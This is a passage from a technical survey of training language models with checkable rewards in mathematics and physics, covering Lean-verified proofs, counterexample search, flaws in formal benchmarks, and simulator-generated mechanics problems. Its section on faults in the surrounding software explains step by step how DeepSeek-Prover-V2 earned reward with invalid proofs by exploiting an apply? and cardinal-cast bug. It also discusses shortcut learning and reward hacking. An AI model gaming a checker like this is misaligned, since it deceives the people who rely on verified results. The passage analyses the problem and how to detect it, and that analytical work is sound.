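*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also deletes hypotheses from theorems, but uses the proof checker Lean instead of a separate program for each conjecture. One model proposes a counterexample, and a second writes a formal proof that some object satisfies the remaining hypotheses but not the conclusion. An answer like 8 could not pass, because the formal statement includes every remaining hypothesis.

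Their partial credit is also better designed than SymCE's. The full proof has a weight of 0.8, and the other 0.2 is for proving that an object can violate the deleted hypothesis. Any real counterexample must do this, since otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. In the example about primes, their partial credit would favour numbers no greater than 2. SymCE's favours primes such as 7, which meets every condition of the original theorem and so can't be a counterexample. On 3,000 held-out problems, the first-attempt success rate was 49% after training with their partial credit and 43% after training without it.

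The drawback is that the second model also has to prove that the counterexample works. Training this prover produced most of the improvement. Two untrained models scored 26.2%, and the score rose to 30.9% after training only the proposer, 47.2% after training only the prover, and 49.8% after training both. Li and colleagues also found that the prover often ignored the proposed object. The proposer can then be rewarded for a wrong suggestion because the proof is valid, or denied credit for a right one because the proof failed. SymCE avoids both problems by testing the object itself, but it only works for conditions that a Python program can decide.

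The formal statement can still fail to match the intended problem. An earlier version of *Learning to Disprove* printed an example where the claim to disprove was that the 14th term of a number sequence differs from 523. A counterexample needs that term to equal 523, but the printed target required it to differ. The paper had labelled a sequence with a 14th term of 0 as a correct answer, and the October 2026 revision withdrew it.

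## Proofs checked by Lean

*Learning to Disprove* uses the proof checker Lean for the final check of a counterexample. The result of a Lean check can also be used as the reward when training a model to prove theorems. Lean is much harder to fool than LADDER's check of integrals, because a proof has to cover every case, with no tolerance and no choice of test points. But Lean checks only the statement it receives, and in 2025 the software around it accepted several invalid proofs.

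### What Lean checks

Lean treats a theorem as a type and a proof as an object of that type. In programming, a type is a kind of data, such as "whole number" or "list of names", and software can check whether an object belongs to it. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give as an example the theorem that if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true. The proof is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. A function that returned them in the original order would produce an object of the wrong type, and Lean would reject it.

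Writing such functions by hand is laborious, so people use tactics, which are commands that build the function step by step. One tactic might split a problem into cases, and another might prove a simple inequality. Some tactics are large programs that may contain bugs, but a small program called the kernel independently checks the finished function. Anyone who relies on a Lean theorem therefore has to trust the kernel and the axioms (three are standard), which are statements that Lean accepts without proof.

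The training program puts the model's proof after the theorem, runs Lean, and gives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to supply an answer key. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used this reward with GRPO, with 256 theorems per round and 32 attempts at each. If only one of the 32 attempts passes, that attempt gets an advantage of √31, or about +5.57, and each failed attempt gets about −0.18. The only accepted proof of a hard theorem therefore has a large effect on the model, which is useful as long as the proof is genuine.

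### AlphaProof and the DeepSeek provers

Early gains from this kind of training were small. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 2024 model with 7 billion parameters, learned first from example proofs and then by reinforcement learning on whether Lean accepted its proofs. According to figures in Kim and Yun (2026), *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, the reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 46.2% to 48% on miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, and from 14.3% to 16% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. A problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeded.

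Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was far stronger even then. It reached a silver-medal score on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, although the full description by Hubert and colleagues appeared only in November 2025. The main obstacle was a shortage of problems, because people had written far fewer in Lean than in ordinary language. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned its Gemini model to translate problems into Lean, a task known as formalization. From about a million problems it produced some 80 million formal statements, with several translations of each problem and new ones as the translator improved. Training then worked as follows:

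1. A scheduling program picks a statement and decides at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove it.
2. A network with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics, and a search program tries them out in Lean, concentrating on the most promising lines.
3. If the search finds a proof or a disproof that Lean accepts, the network trains on its steps. Failed attempts do not affect the network.

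AlphaProof thus learns by imitating its own successes, whereas GRPO also makes failed attempts less probable.

Many of the translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, the translator correctly translated 60% of a test set of 50 Olympiad problems on a single try, but only a third of the combinatorics problems. Hubert and colleagues argue that this does little harm in training, because a mistranslated statement is still a mathematical statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. If AlphaProof could only prove statements, a false one would never yield a success.

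For the Olympiad itself, experts translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants had solved. Each proof took two to three days of extra training on variants of the problem. When a problem required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

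DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from April 2025, breaks theorems into smaller pieces. A general-purpose model writes an outline of the proof in Lean and leaves the intermediate steps blank, and a smaller prover fills them in. The completed proofs are then used for supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning with the reward of 1 or 0. The largest version, with 671 billion parameters, solved 61.9% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt each and 88.9% with up to 8,192, with the kernel checking the proofs in both cases.

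University-level problems were much harder for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which solved 5.3% of a held-out set from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, according to Hubert and colleagues. AlphaProof solved 27.9% with an average of two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 56.1% with extra training that took the equivalent of 500 chip-days per problem. AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning run had already used about 80,000 chip-days, and translating the problems had used about 100,000.

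### Rewards for shorter proofs

AlphaProof's reward also depends on the length of the proof. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a proof with five tactics scores −5. The network learns to predict this score, and the search favours tactics with a better prediction. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the part with the longest proof counts towards the score. For example, two parts that need two and eight tactics score −8, while two parts that need five each score −5, although both pairs need ten tactics in total. Training therefore encourages splits into parts of similar difficulty.

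The score gives every tactic equal weight, although some carry out far more proof steps than others. A proof that is short by this measure may therefore be hard to read or slow to check.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Kim and Yun tried limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds per proof and treated anything slower as a failure. Five seconds gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer. Fifteen seconds gave the best results overall, and limits of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes beat 30. Kim and Yun suggest that a moderate limit steers the model towards concise proofs, which are less likely to contain errors. A 15-second limit rejects a correct proof that takes 20 seconds, but such false negatives may do more good than harm here.

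### Using the first failing step

With an outcome reward, a proof that fails at its last step earns the same as one that fails at its first. Lean's error messages show where a proof went wrong, and Kim and Yun, whose paper appeared at ICLR 2026, use them to score each tactic:

- 1 if Lean accepts the whole proof
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error
- −0.10 if the tactic contains the first error or comes after it

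Everything after the first error counts as a failure because it depends on a faulty step. The training program subtracts the share of accepted proofs in the group from each score and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token. That token is usually part of the tactic's name, so the extra term affects the choice of tactic.

Suppose Lean accepts two of eight proofs, and one of the rejected proofs has five tactics and first fails at the third. The advantages are:

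| Part of the output | Ordinary advantage | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proof, first token of each tactic | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| Rejected proof, first token of tactics 1 and 2 | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| Rejected proof, first token of tactics 3 to 5 | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| Rejected proof, all other tokens | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |

The valid steps in the rejected proof don't get positive credit. Training discourages them slightly less than the failing steps, but more than plain GRPO would. Withholding positive credit is reasonable because a step can be valid and still useless. If valid steps in failed proofs earned a positive reward, a model might learn to pad its proofs with irrelevant facts, much as the programming model in *Agnostics* learned to collect partial credit by printing "0".

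Unlike plain GRPO, the method also provides a signal when all eight proofs fail: the sound steps get −0.05 and the failing ones −0.10.

Kim and Yun tested the method on STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters, and on a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with additional fine-tuning. The percentages of problems solved were:

| Model and test | Attempts | Before | Outcome reward only | With step scores |
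|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 32 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 64 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 32 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 64 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek, miniF2F | 32 | 54.9 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek, miniF2F | 64 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek, ProofNet | 32 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek, ProofNet | 64 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

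The step scores added 0.9 points on average, and 1.4 at most, compared with the outcome reward alone. On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, 1.4 points is three or four problems, and many of the reported scores have a standard deviation of half a point or more. The improvement is small but probably real, since it shows up in seven of the eight comparisons. The step scores also take almost no extra computation, because Lean has to run on every proof anyway.

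The location of the error may not be the main reason for the improvement. When Kim and Yun gave sound and failing steps in rejected proofs the same score, STP-Lean still did better than with the outcome reward alone in three of its four comparisons. Some of the benefit may come from putting more weight on the choice of tactic.

### When the Lean statement is wrong

A Lean proof establishes exactly the statement written in Lean, which may differ from what its author meant. Subtraction is a common cause. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting one from another must return a natural number, so the result is 0 whenever the true answer would be negative. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0 is therefore a theorem. This convention is deliberate, but it can change a problem without anyone noticing.

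Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found an example in FormalMath, a set of 5,560 problems. Let M contain all numbers of the form a² + 1 and N all numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to show that N contains all of M and something more. This is true, because b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, which gives every number in M and also 1. But the translation uses natural numbers, so Lean calculates b² − 4b as 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3:

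| b | True value of b² − 4b + 5 | Value in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In Lean, N therefore consists of 5, 10, 17 and so on, while M still contains 2. N is now only a part of M, so the statement is false and every attempt to prove it gets 0, however good the model is. Using integers instead of natural numbers would fix the problem.

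Contradictory hypotheses have the opposite effect and make a theorem far too easy to prove. Suppose a theorem is about a number x that is greater than 3 and less than 2. No such number exists, so any conclusion about x follows. Logicians call such a theorem vacuously true, and Lean accepts a proof that only derives the contradiction.

An early version of CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, contained a less obvious case. The problem concerns an endless repeating sequence of the letters a and b whose shortest period is N, meaning that N is the smallest shift that leaves the sequence unchanged. The translation expressed "shortest" by saying that no number smaller than N is a period. This leads to a contradiction:

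1. Zero is smaller than N, so by hypothesis it is not a period.
2. Shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero is a period.

The original problem asks for a proof that at least n words of a certain kind appear in the sequence. The same short argument from the contradiction would also prove that there are a million such words, or none. The argument would earn the full reward in training, although it involves no combinatorics. The hypothesis should have been that no positive number smaller than N is a period, and CombiBench's developers have since corrected the problem.

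Other translations leave out part of the task. A problem from the 1983 Olympiad requires a proof of an inequality and the cases in which its two sides are equal, but several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also describe a case from research mathematics, in which the AI system Aristotle solved the Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

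### How common the errors are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such errors and ran them on five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench, which DeepSeek released with its second prover. The programs produced 4,833 findings, and 398 of them included a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a contradiction in the hypotheses. Gupta and Joshi cite the audit as evidence that checker errors affect formal proofs too.

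These totals don't give an error rate. The audit covered 13 overlapping versions of the five benchmarks, including seven of miniF2F, so it counted some errors several times. Most of the findings are only warnings, for example about a division where the program could not confirm that the divisor was nonzero. About half of the 398 proven cases seem to arise because ProverBench states many of its problems as axioms. Since Lean accepts axioms without proof, a model could "prove" such a problem by citing it.

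However, programs like these miss most errors of meaning. The audit could prove only five faults in the original ProofNet. *Ground False* examined 367 ProofNet translations and found that 56% were flawed: 104 were false, and another 100 were unfaithful to the original exercise in some other way.

Language models can look for errors of meaning, but they raise many false alarms, so people still have to make the final decision. In a test on 92 problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

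These errors can raise or lower a model's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that they had proved to be faulty. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Correcting statements in ProofNet that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

The errors matter even more when a model translates the problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) combined a translator with a reported accuracy of about 97% and a prover that solved 70.8% of miniF2F. If the two figures were reliable and independent, the combination should have solved about 69% of the problems. When people compared the final proofs with the original problems, they found that it had solved only 34.8%, partly because the translator was less accurate than reported.

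### Faults in the surrounding software

All of these errors are in the statements, and the kernel handles each of them correctly. But a model can also earn the reward without proving the Lean statement. Lean has a placeholder for unwritten proofs, `sorry`, which benchmarks often use for their open problems. It also lets later proofs cite the unproved statement. Proofs can cite added axioms in the same way. The tactic `native_decide` proves a statement by running compiled code, so the result depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have led to "proofs" of false statements.

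DeepSeek-Prover-V2 profited from a subtler fault. It involved the tactic `apply?`, which searches Lean's library for a theorem that would finish the current step. The invalid proofs worked like this:

1. At the difficult step, the proof calls `apply?`, which inserts a placeholder. Normally, Lean would warn that the proof is incomplete.
2. The proof also converts ordinary numbers into cardinals, which measure the sizes of sets, including infinite ones. This causes a technical mismatch.
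3. Because of the mismatch, Lean stops processing the theorem before the kernel receives it and before the warning appears.
4. Lean reports no errors, so the program that runs it counts the proof as correct.

For example, one Putnam problem is to prove that ab is at most n for a certain block of a rows and b columns in an n × n table of 1s and −1s. The model's proof rewrites ab and n as cardinals, then calls `apply?` to prove the inequality itself, which is the whole problem.

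Ren and colleagues noticed the pattern but interpreted it as a skill. They report that their smaller, 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 Putnam problems that the larger one had not, and that it often used cardinals, which the larger model did not. They call this finding unexpected and present it under the heading of skill discovery by reinforcement learning.

Other Lean users traced the pattern to the fault. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, a summary on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) counted at least three invalid proofs, one in miniF2F and two among the smaller model's Putnam solutions. As of early May 2025, DeepSeek's team had not responded. The known effect on the miniF2F score was one problem, but Rute considered the other Putnam results suspicious because the smaller model used the trick so often. Later versions of Lean have fixed the fault.

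Rute describes the trick as something the model learned, which fits how the reward works. If an invalid proof is the only one of 32 that the program accepts, its advantage is +5.57, the same as a valid proof would get. The way DeepSeek selected training problems may have made this worse. It kept only problems that the model could already solve, and if it used the same faulty check to decide this, the model may have "solved" some of them only by using the trick. But without counts from before and after reinforcement learning, it is hard to say how much that training increased the model's use of the trick.

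### Checking proofs a second time

Several tools can recheck a proof independently, but they detect different faults. Rute considered which of them would have exposed the problem in the DeepSeek proofs. Recompiling the proofs would not have. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem would have, but only indirectly, through an error that the theorem did not exist. A program called lean4checker, which reruns the kernel on compiled theorems, would have missed the problem because the invalid theorem was not in the compiled file. Rute still regards lean4checker as the gold standard in general and recommends using it alongside the list of axioms.

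The Lean community has since released comparator, which accepts only a conservative set of axioms and rejects risky tactics such as `native_decide`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues consider it an important step but caution that it doesn't cover every fault. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, describes a tool that inspects the axioms and looks for banned tactics. The tool also checks the Lean statement itself, by searching for counterexamples and estimating how well the statement matches the original problem.

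During its search, AlphaProof uses a temporary axiom to set some goals aside while it works on others. It therefore has a built-in safeguard that runs every finished proof through the standard Lean program again as a complete file and checks that the proof depends only on the three standard axioms.

Rechecking proofs only after training keeps the published score accurate, but by then the model may already have learned to exploit a fault in the original check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues therefore recommend using the strictest available check in the reward itself. This slows training, but retraining the model would probably take more time.

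### The Riemann hypothesis

The most prominent Lean proof written with AI so far is of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released its 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The communities around Lean and Mathlib, the shared library on which most Lean mathematics builds, certified the proof a day later after several independent checks, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

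Nobody could check 17 million lines by reading them, but the hypothesis is short, so mathematicians can inspect its Lean statement and the definitions it uses, and let the kernel check the rest. A mistranslation is therefore much less likely than in a benchmark with thousands of machine-translated problems. The certificate establishes that the theorem is true, but it isn't evidence that rewards from Lean produced this ability, because it contains no information about how Claude was trained.

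A shorter version, with 76,000 lines, followed five days after the release. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed both versions by computer, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

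## Mechanics problems with computed answers: BeamPERL and Sim2Reason

A Lean proof has to hold in every case, whereas a checker in mechanics usually tests a single number, such as the force on a support or the speed of a block after a collision. Two studies trained language models with this kind of reward and reached very different conclusions. In *BeamPERL*, Hage and Buehler (2026) trained a small model on problems about loaded beams and concluded that it had learned a procedure for one type of beam rather than the laws behind it. In *Sim2Reason*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) trained models on randomly generated scenes from a physics simulator, and the models got better at International Physics Olympiad problems, which were not in the training data. The rewards were similar, so differences in the training problems and tests probably explain most of the disagreement.

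### A beam on two supports

A beam that rests on two supports pushes down on them, and they push back up with forces called reactions. Two rules determine the reactions. The upward forces must equal the load, and the turning effects around any point must cancel. A turning effect, or moment, is a force multiplied by its distance from that point.

A beam 5 metres long has a support at each end and carries a load of 10 kilonewtons (kN) 2 metres from the left. Around the left support, the right reaction times 5 must equal 10 times 2, so the right reaction is 4 kN and the left one is 6 kN. If the right support moves to the 4-metre mark, so that the last metre of the beam hangs free, the same rules apply with only that distance changed. The right reaction times 4 must now equal 10 times 2, so both reactions are 5 kN.

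One can also take a shortcut and multiply each load by its distance from the left end, add the results and divide by the length of the beam. This gives the right-hand reaction, and subtracting it from the total load gives the left-hand one.

| 5-metre beam | Correct reactions (left, right) | Shortcut (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| Supports at 0 and 5 m, 10 kN at 2 m | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Supports at 0 and 5 m, 10 kN at 2 m and at 4 m | 8, 12 | 8, 12 |
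| Supports at 0 and 4 m, 10 kN at 2 m | 5, 5 | 6, 4 |

The shortcut works for any number of loads as long as the supports are at the ends of the beam, because the beam's length then equals the distance between the supports. If every training problem has this layout, a model that uses the shortcut earns the same reward as one that works out the moments properly.

### BeamPERL's training problems

Every beam in BeamPERL's training set was supported at its ends and carried one load. Hage and Buehler combined three lengths, three loads and 21 load positions into 189 beams, and a language model wrote four versions of the question for each. A symbolic solver computed the exact support reactions.

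The checker distinguishes only 33 answers among the 189 beams. The load positions are fixed fractions of the length, so the length doesn't affect the answer. A load near the left end also gives the same two numbers as one equally near the right end.

Hage and Buehler used GRPO, with four rollouts per question, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. A third of the reward was for the right format and two thirds for the right numbers, with no credit for getting only one reaction right.

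The checker compares the numbers in the answer box with the two correct values, with a tolerance of 0.0001. It ignores their order, so in the first example above, a model that swapped the forces, putting 4 kN on the left and 6 kN on the right, would pass. An answer can also pass with a force in the wrong direction. In one output that the paper presents as correct, the beam carries a load of 13P, where P is a unit of force. The model concludes that the right support pushes up with 6.825P and the left one pushes down with 6.175P. With these forces the beam would fall, but the answer passes because the box contains only their sizes, which are right. If the model had to give directions in the box, a separate test of whether the forces balance would catch this error.

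### More loads and moved supports

The test had 24 new problems: four with one load, eight with several loads, and 12 with one or both supports moved inwards. Hage and Buehler tested the model at nine points during training and report the best of these checkpoints:

| Measure | Before training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 3 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| At least one of seven answers right | 7 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
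| At least four of seven answers right | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The abstract describes the first row as a 66.7% improvement, but this is a gain of only two problems out of 24. Hage and Buehler also used the same 24 problems to pick the best checkpoint, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is. They say they designed the set to compare types of problem, not to measure performance precisely.

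The chance of at least one right answer in seven attempts rose throughout training on beams with several loads, but on beams with moved supports it peaked after 80 to 120 training questions and then fell. A model that had learned something like the shortcut would show this pattern, because extra loads only add terms to a familiar sum, while a moved support changes the distances.

One published output supports this explanation more directly. The beam is 9L long (L is a unit of length), with supports at 0.9L and 8.1L and a load of 13P in the middle. The best checkpoint takes moments around the left support but gives that support's own reaction a distance of 0.9L, which is its distance from the end of the beam, instead of zero. In training the left support was always at the end of the beam, so measuring from the end never caused an error. The model gets an impossible equation, tries again from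 the other support and finds the right answer, 6.5P on each side.

However, a correct answer to this problem doesn't show whether the model used real mechanics or the shortcut, because the beam is symmetrical and the shortcut also gives 6.5P on each side. According to the paper's description of the test set, four of the 12 problems with moved supports have equal reactions, and a model could get all four right by splitting the load in half.

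The checker may also have rejected some correct work. The model never solved more than two of the four single-load problems, even with seven attempts. Two of the four load positions that Hage and Buehler list for these beams, a third and two thirds of the way along, give reactions of 4.333...P and 8.666...P. An answer rounded to 4.33P fails because the error of 0.0033 exceeds the tolerance. This never mattered in training, where every answer had at most two decimal places. The paper doesn't identify the two unsolved problems, but rounding may explain the 50% ceiling.

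### A steady reward and a failing model

The average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.8 over the first 120 training questions and stayed near 0.8 until training ended after 360. After the first 120 questions, the model got worse at beams with moved supports and at competition mathematics. The final checkpoint failed every attempt at the symmetrical beam above. One attempt begins sensibly, then becomes a jumble of English, Chinese and invented words, though it still uses the required tags.

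The reward did not reveal the collapse because it measured performance only on training questions, where the model still did well. Hage and Buehler consider the collapse consistent with reward hacking. This uses the term loosely, since garbled text earns nothing for accuracy and at most a third of the reward for format. It seems more likely that the model forgot skills its training no longer exercised.

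The update rule may be partly responsible, because BeamPERL used neither GRPO's usual limit on each update nor a KL penalty. Hage and Buehler suggest trying the penalty and stopping training earlier.

Hage and Buehler conclude that models trained with exact physics rewards learn solution templates instead of an understanding of the equations. The study doesn't establish this as a general rule, because it didn't include training with the same reward on a more varied set of beams. They acknowledge that the narrow training set could be the cause. Adding beams with moved supports to that set would be an easy way to test this.

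### Scenes from a simulator

Sim2Reason varies its problems by using a small language that describes mechanical scenes at three levels. A body is a single object, such as a block, a sphere or a pulley. An entity is a group of bodies that fit together in a physically sensible way, with marked points where other entities can attach. For example, one entity is a block on a slope with a place for a string on either side. Others cover collisions, rolling objects, orbits, rockets and charged particles. A scene is a random combination of connected entities.

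Making a training question takes four steps:

1. A program assembles a random scene and translates it into code for MuJoCo, a physics simulator.
2. MuJoCo runs the scene and records positions, velocities, forces, energies and string tensions over time.
3. The program picks a body, a quantity and a moment at random. Ready-made sentences for each entity turn the scene into a written problem.
4. The recorded value becomes the answer, unless one of the filters described below removes the question.

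One example describes blocks and a wall on a smooth table, with a spring joining two of the blocks, and asks for the velocity of one block after 5.44 seconds. The simulator's answer is 0.8802 metres per second.

The models never see a simulation. They read a written problem, write a solution and get a reward for the final number, just as they would with a textbook and an answer key. The simulator produces problems and answers without limit. Public accounts of the project make this sound more like an experiment than it is. In Carnegie Mellon University's own report, *CMU Researchers Train AI To Learn From Simulations* (Lindahl, 2026), Deepak Pathak, one of the researchers, says the models learn "by observing how the world evolves".

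The model could also write the simulation itself. Prabhudesai and colleagues tried this early on, but the models' code often failed to run or simulated the physics incorrectly.

### Removing questions with shortcuts

Random scenes produce many bad questions. Sometimes a block hits a pulley or falls off a slope, which the written problem does not mention. The program looks for sudden jumps in acceleration and discards the recording from that point on.

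A less obvious problem is that a model can answer some questions correctly while ignoring part of the scene. Suppose a string joins two blocks of 2 kg and 3 kg on a smooth table, and a force of 10 newtons pulls them along. Both accelerate at 10/5 = 2 metres per second squared. A model that misreads the two blocks as a single 5-kg block gets the same answer, so a correct answer earns the reward whether or not the model took the string into account.

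Prabhudesai and colleagues test for this by simulating altered versions of each scene, with an entity removed or a moving joint made rigid. If the answer stays the same in any altered version, they discard the question. This removes some reasonable physics questions, since treating two blocks as one is often a sensible step. But filtering helped Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. It scored 5.7% on Olympiad problems before training, 7.1% after training on unfiltered questions and 13.2% after training on filtered ones.

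A similar test would have revealed the weakness in BeamPERL's training set, where replacing "distance between the supports" with "length of the beam" changes none of the 189 answers. But Sim2Reason's filter only detects shortcuts that amount to removing parts or gluing them together.

### How close an answer must be

An anonymous draft of *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* describes the reward as exact correctness, but this can't mean matching every digit, because a model that answers 0.88 when the simulator recorded 0.8802 has solved the problem.

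The tolerance also affects which shortcuts are rewarded. For example, when a 1-kg block slides down a smooth 30-degree wedge of 20 kg that is free to slide on a smooth floor, the block accelerates down the slope at 5.09 metres per second squared relative to the wedge. A model that wrongly treats the wedge as fixed gets 4.91, which is 3.6% too low. That answer would fail with a tolerance of 1% but pass with a tolerance of 5%. The filter might not remove this question, because fixing the wedge does change the answer slightly. The filter should therefore treat two answers as equal whenever their difference is within the reward's tolerance.

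### Scores on Olympiad problems

The main test was a set of 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad, dating from 1967 to 2025. Captions written by GPT-4o replaced the diagrams. Training usually lasted 200 steps with 32 questions each, or about 6,400 questions. The paper's latest version gives these results, in percent:

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 | 13.2 | +7.5 |
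| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8 | 25.2 | +5.4 |

The stronger Qwen3-30B reached 40.0% after 100 steps. According to the abstract, gains were 5 to 10 points across model sizes. An earlier version of the project's web page listed smaller gains for some models: 1.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 4.4 for the 14-billion-parameter model, and 4.4 for Qwen3-30B, which started at 35.6%. It listed 5.3 points for the 72-billion-parameter model. Larger models do not gain more in either set of figures. With 77 problems, a five-point gain means about four more solved on average.

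The improvement seems real, since it appeared in every model tested, but simulated physics may not account for all of it. Qwen2.5-3B reached 10.0% after reinforcement learning on 17,000 ordinary mathematics problems, so training on mathematics alone produced more than half of the gain. With Qwen2.5-32B, Sim2Reason scored 25.2%, about the same as DAPO-32B (24.7%) and LIMO-32B (25.5%), two models trained on mathematics from the same base. The paper reports that Sim2Reason outperforms both, but that comparison uses the 40.0% from Qwen3-30B, which was already ahead of them before training.

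A comparison with P1 is fairer, because its 30-billion-parameter version also builds on Qwen3-30B and was trained on more than 5,000 physics problems from textbooks and olympiads. That version scored 38.6%, about one problem fewer than Sim2Reason. This suggests that generated problems can roughly replace collected ones, which is useful where good problems are scarce. None of these scores is close to the best available. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) notes that several systems have reached gold-medal level on Physics Olympiad problems, and *P1* reports a gold-medal result on the 2025 Olympiad.

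Qwen2.5-32B also improved on tests other than the Olympiad. Its score rose 3.7 points on PHYSICS (textbook problems), 4.4 on MATH500 (mathematics) and 17.9 on JEEBench (problems from an Indian university entrance exam). The JEEBench gain is so much larger than the others that part of it may come from giving answers in the expected form, as Lyu found for other models on multiple-choice tests. Prabhudesai and colleagues did not test this.

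### Imitation or reinforcement learning

For comparison, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B by supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 solutions written by stronger OpenAI models. Its score on simulator questions rose from 14% to 16%, but its Olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9%. Reinforcement learning raised the two scores to 32.0% and 25.2%. The researchers argue that imitation moved the model too far from its original behaviour, so it lost some general skills.

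*Synthetic Physics as Supervision*, which appeared at ICML 2026 as *Sim2Reason* did, found almost the reverse. It trained Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that also takes images, on 14,597 simulated scenes of solid objects and fluids, with answers taken directly from the simulator. In one example from the *PhysSim-VLM Dataset*, the model is shown 0.6 seconds of two objects moving and has to predict when they will collide. The simulator recorded 0.778 seconds, which rounds to the expected answer of 0.78.

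Supervised fine-tuning on these scenes raised the model's score on PhysBench, a test of physical reasoning about images and videos, from 40.7% to 47.6%. A further stage of GRPO with rewards from the simulator raised the total gain from 6.9 to 7.0 points, a difference of about ten of the test's 9,786 questions, which is well within chance variation. The GRPO stage improved scores on questions about relationships between objects, which the training had not covered, so it must have slightly lowered some other scores. The whole project cost less than $30.

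These results conflict less than they seem to. Most PhysBench questions require judging what a picture shows, and a model can learn a lot about that from short examples with correct answers. An Olympiad problem takes a long chain of steps, and imitating another model's chains can disrupt how a model already solves problems. The studies also used different amounts of training. The simulator's answers were useful in each study, whichever way the model learned from them.

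### Why the conclusions differ

Sim2Reason found transfer and BeamPERL found limits to it, most likely because Sim2Reason's problems are more varied. In BeamPERL, a model can earn nearly all of the reward with a procedure that works for one beam layout. No such procedure works for all of Sim2Reason's pulleys, collisions, orbits and rolling spheres, so general habits such as writing down the right equations and calculating carefully help more. The effect of the shortcut filter on Qwen2.5-3B also supports this explanation.

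Model size probably matters less. BeamPERL's model had only 1.5 billion parameters, but in Sim2Reason the smallest model, with 3 billion, improved more than the 32-billion-parameter model. The update rules may matter too. In the formula in Sim2Reason's draft, a model stops gaining from making an output more probable once it has moved too far from the original model. BeamPERL had no such limit.

The tests also measured different things. Hage and Buehler changed one feature of the problem at a time, which is a good way to detect reliance on a template. Prabhudesai and colleagues measured average scores on mixed sets of problems. These averages can rise even if the model still relies on templates for some of the problems. BeamPERL's results show that averages can mislead. Its best checkpoint solved one more problem out of 40 on one mathematics competition and two more out of 30 on another, and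 those scores alone would have looked like modest evidence of transfer.

Prabhudesai and colleagues give one example from outside their simulator, a problem in which a rocket leaves a planet near a star. The 32-billion-parameter model solved it in none of eight attempts before training and in four of eight afterwards. However, the scene language already includes a rocket leaving a planet, so only the star is new. A stronger test would alter training scenes systematically, for example by moving a pivot or reversing a slope, and measure how often the trained model solves the new versions.

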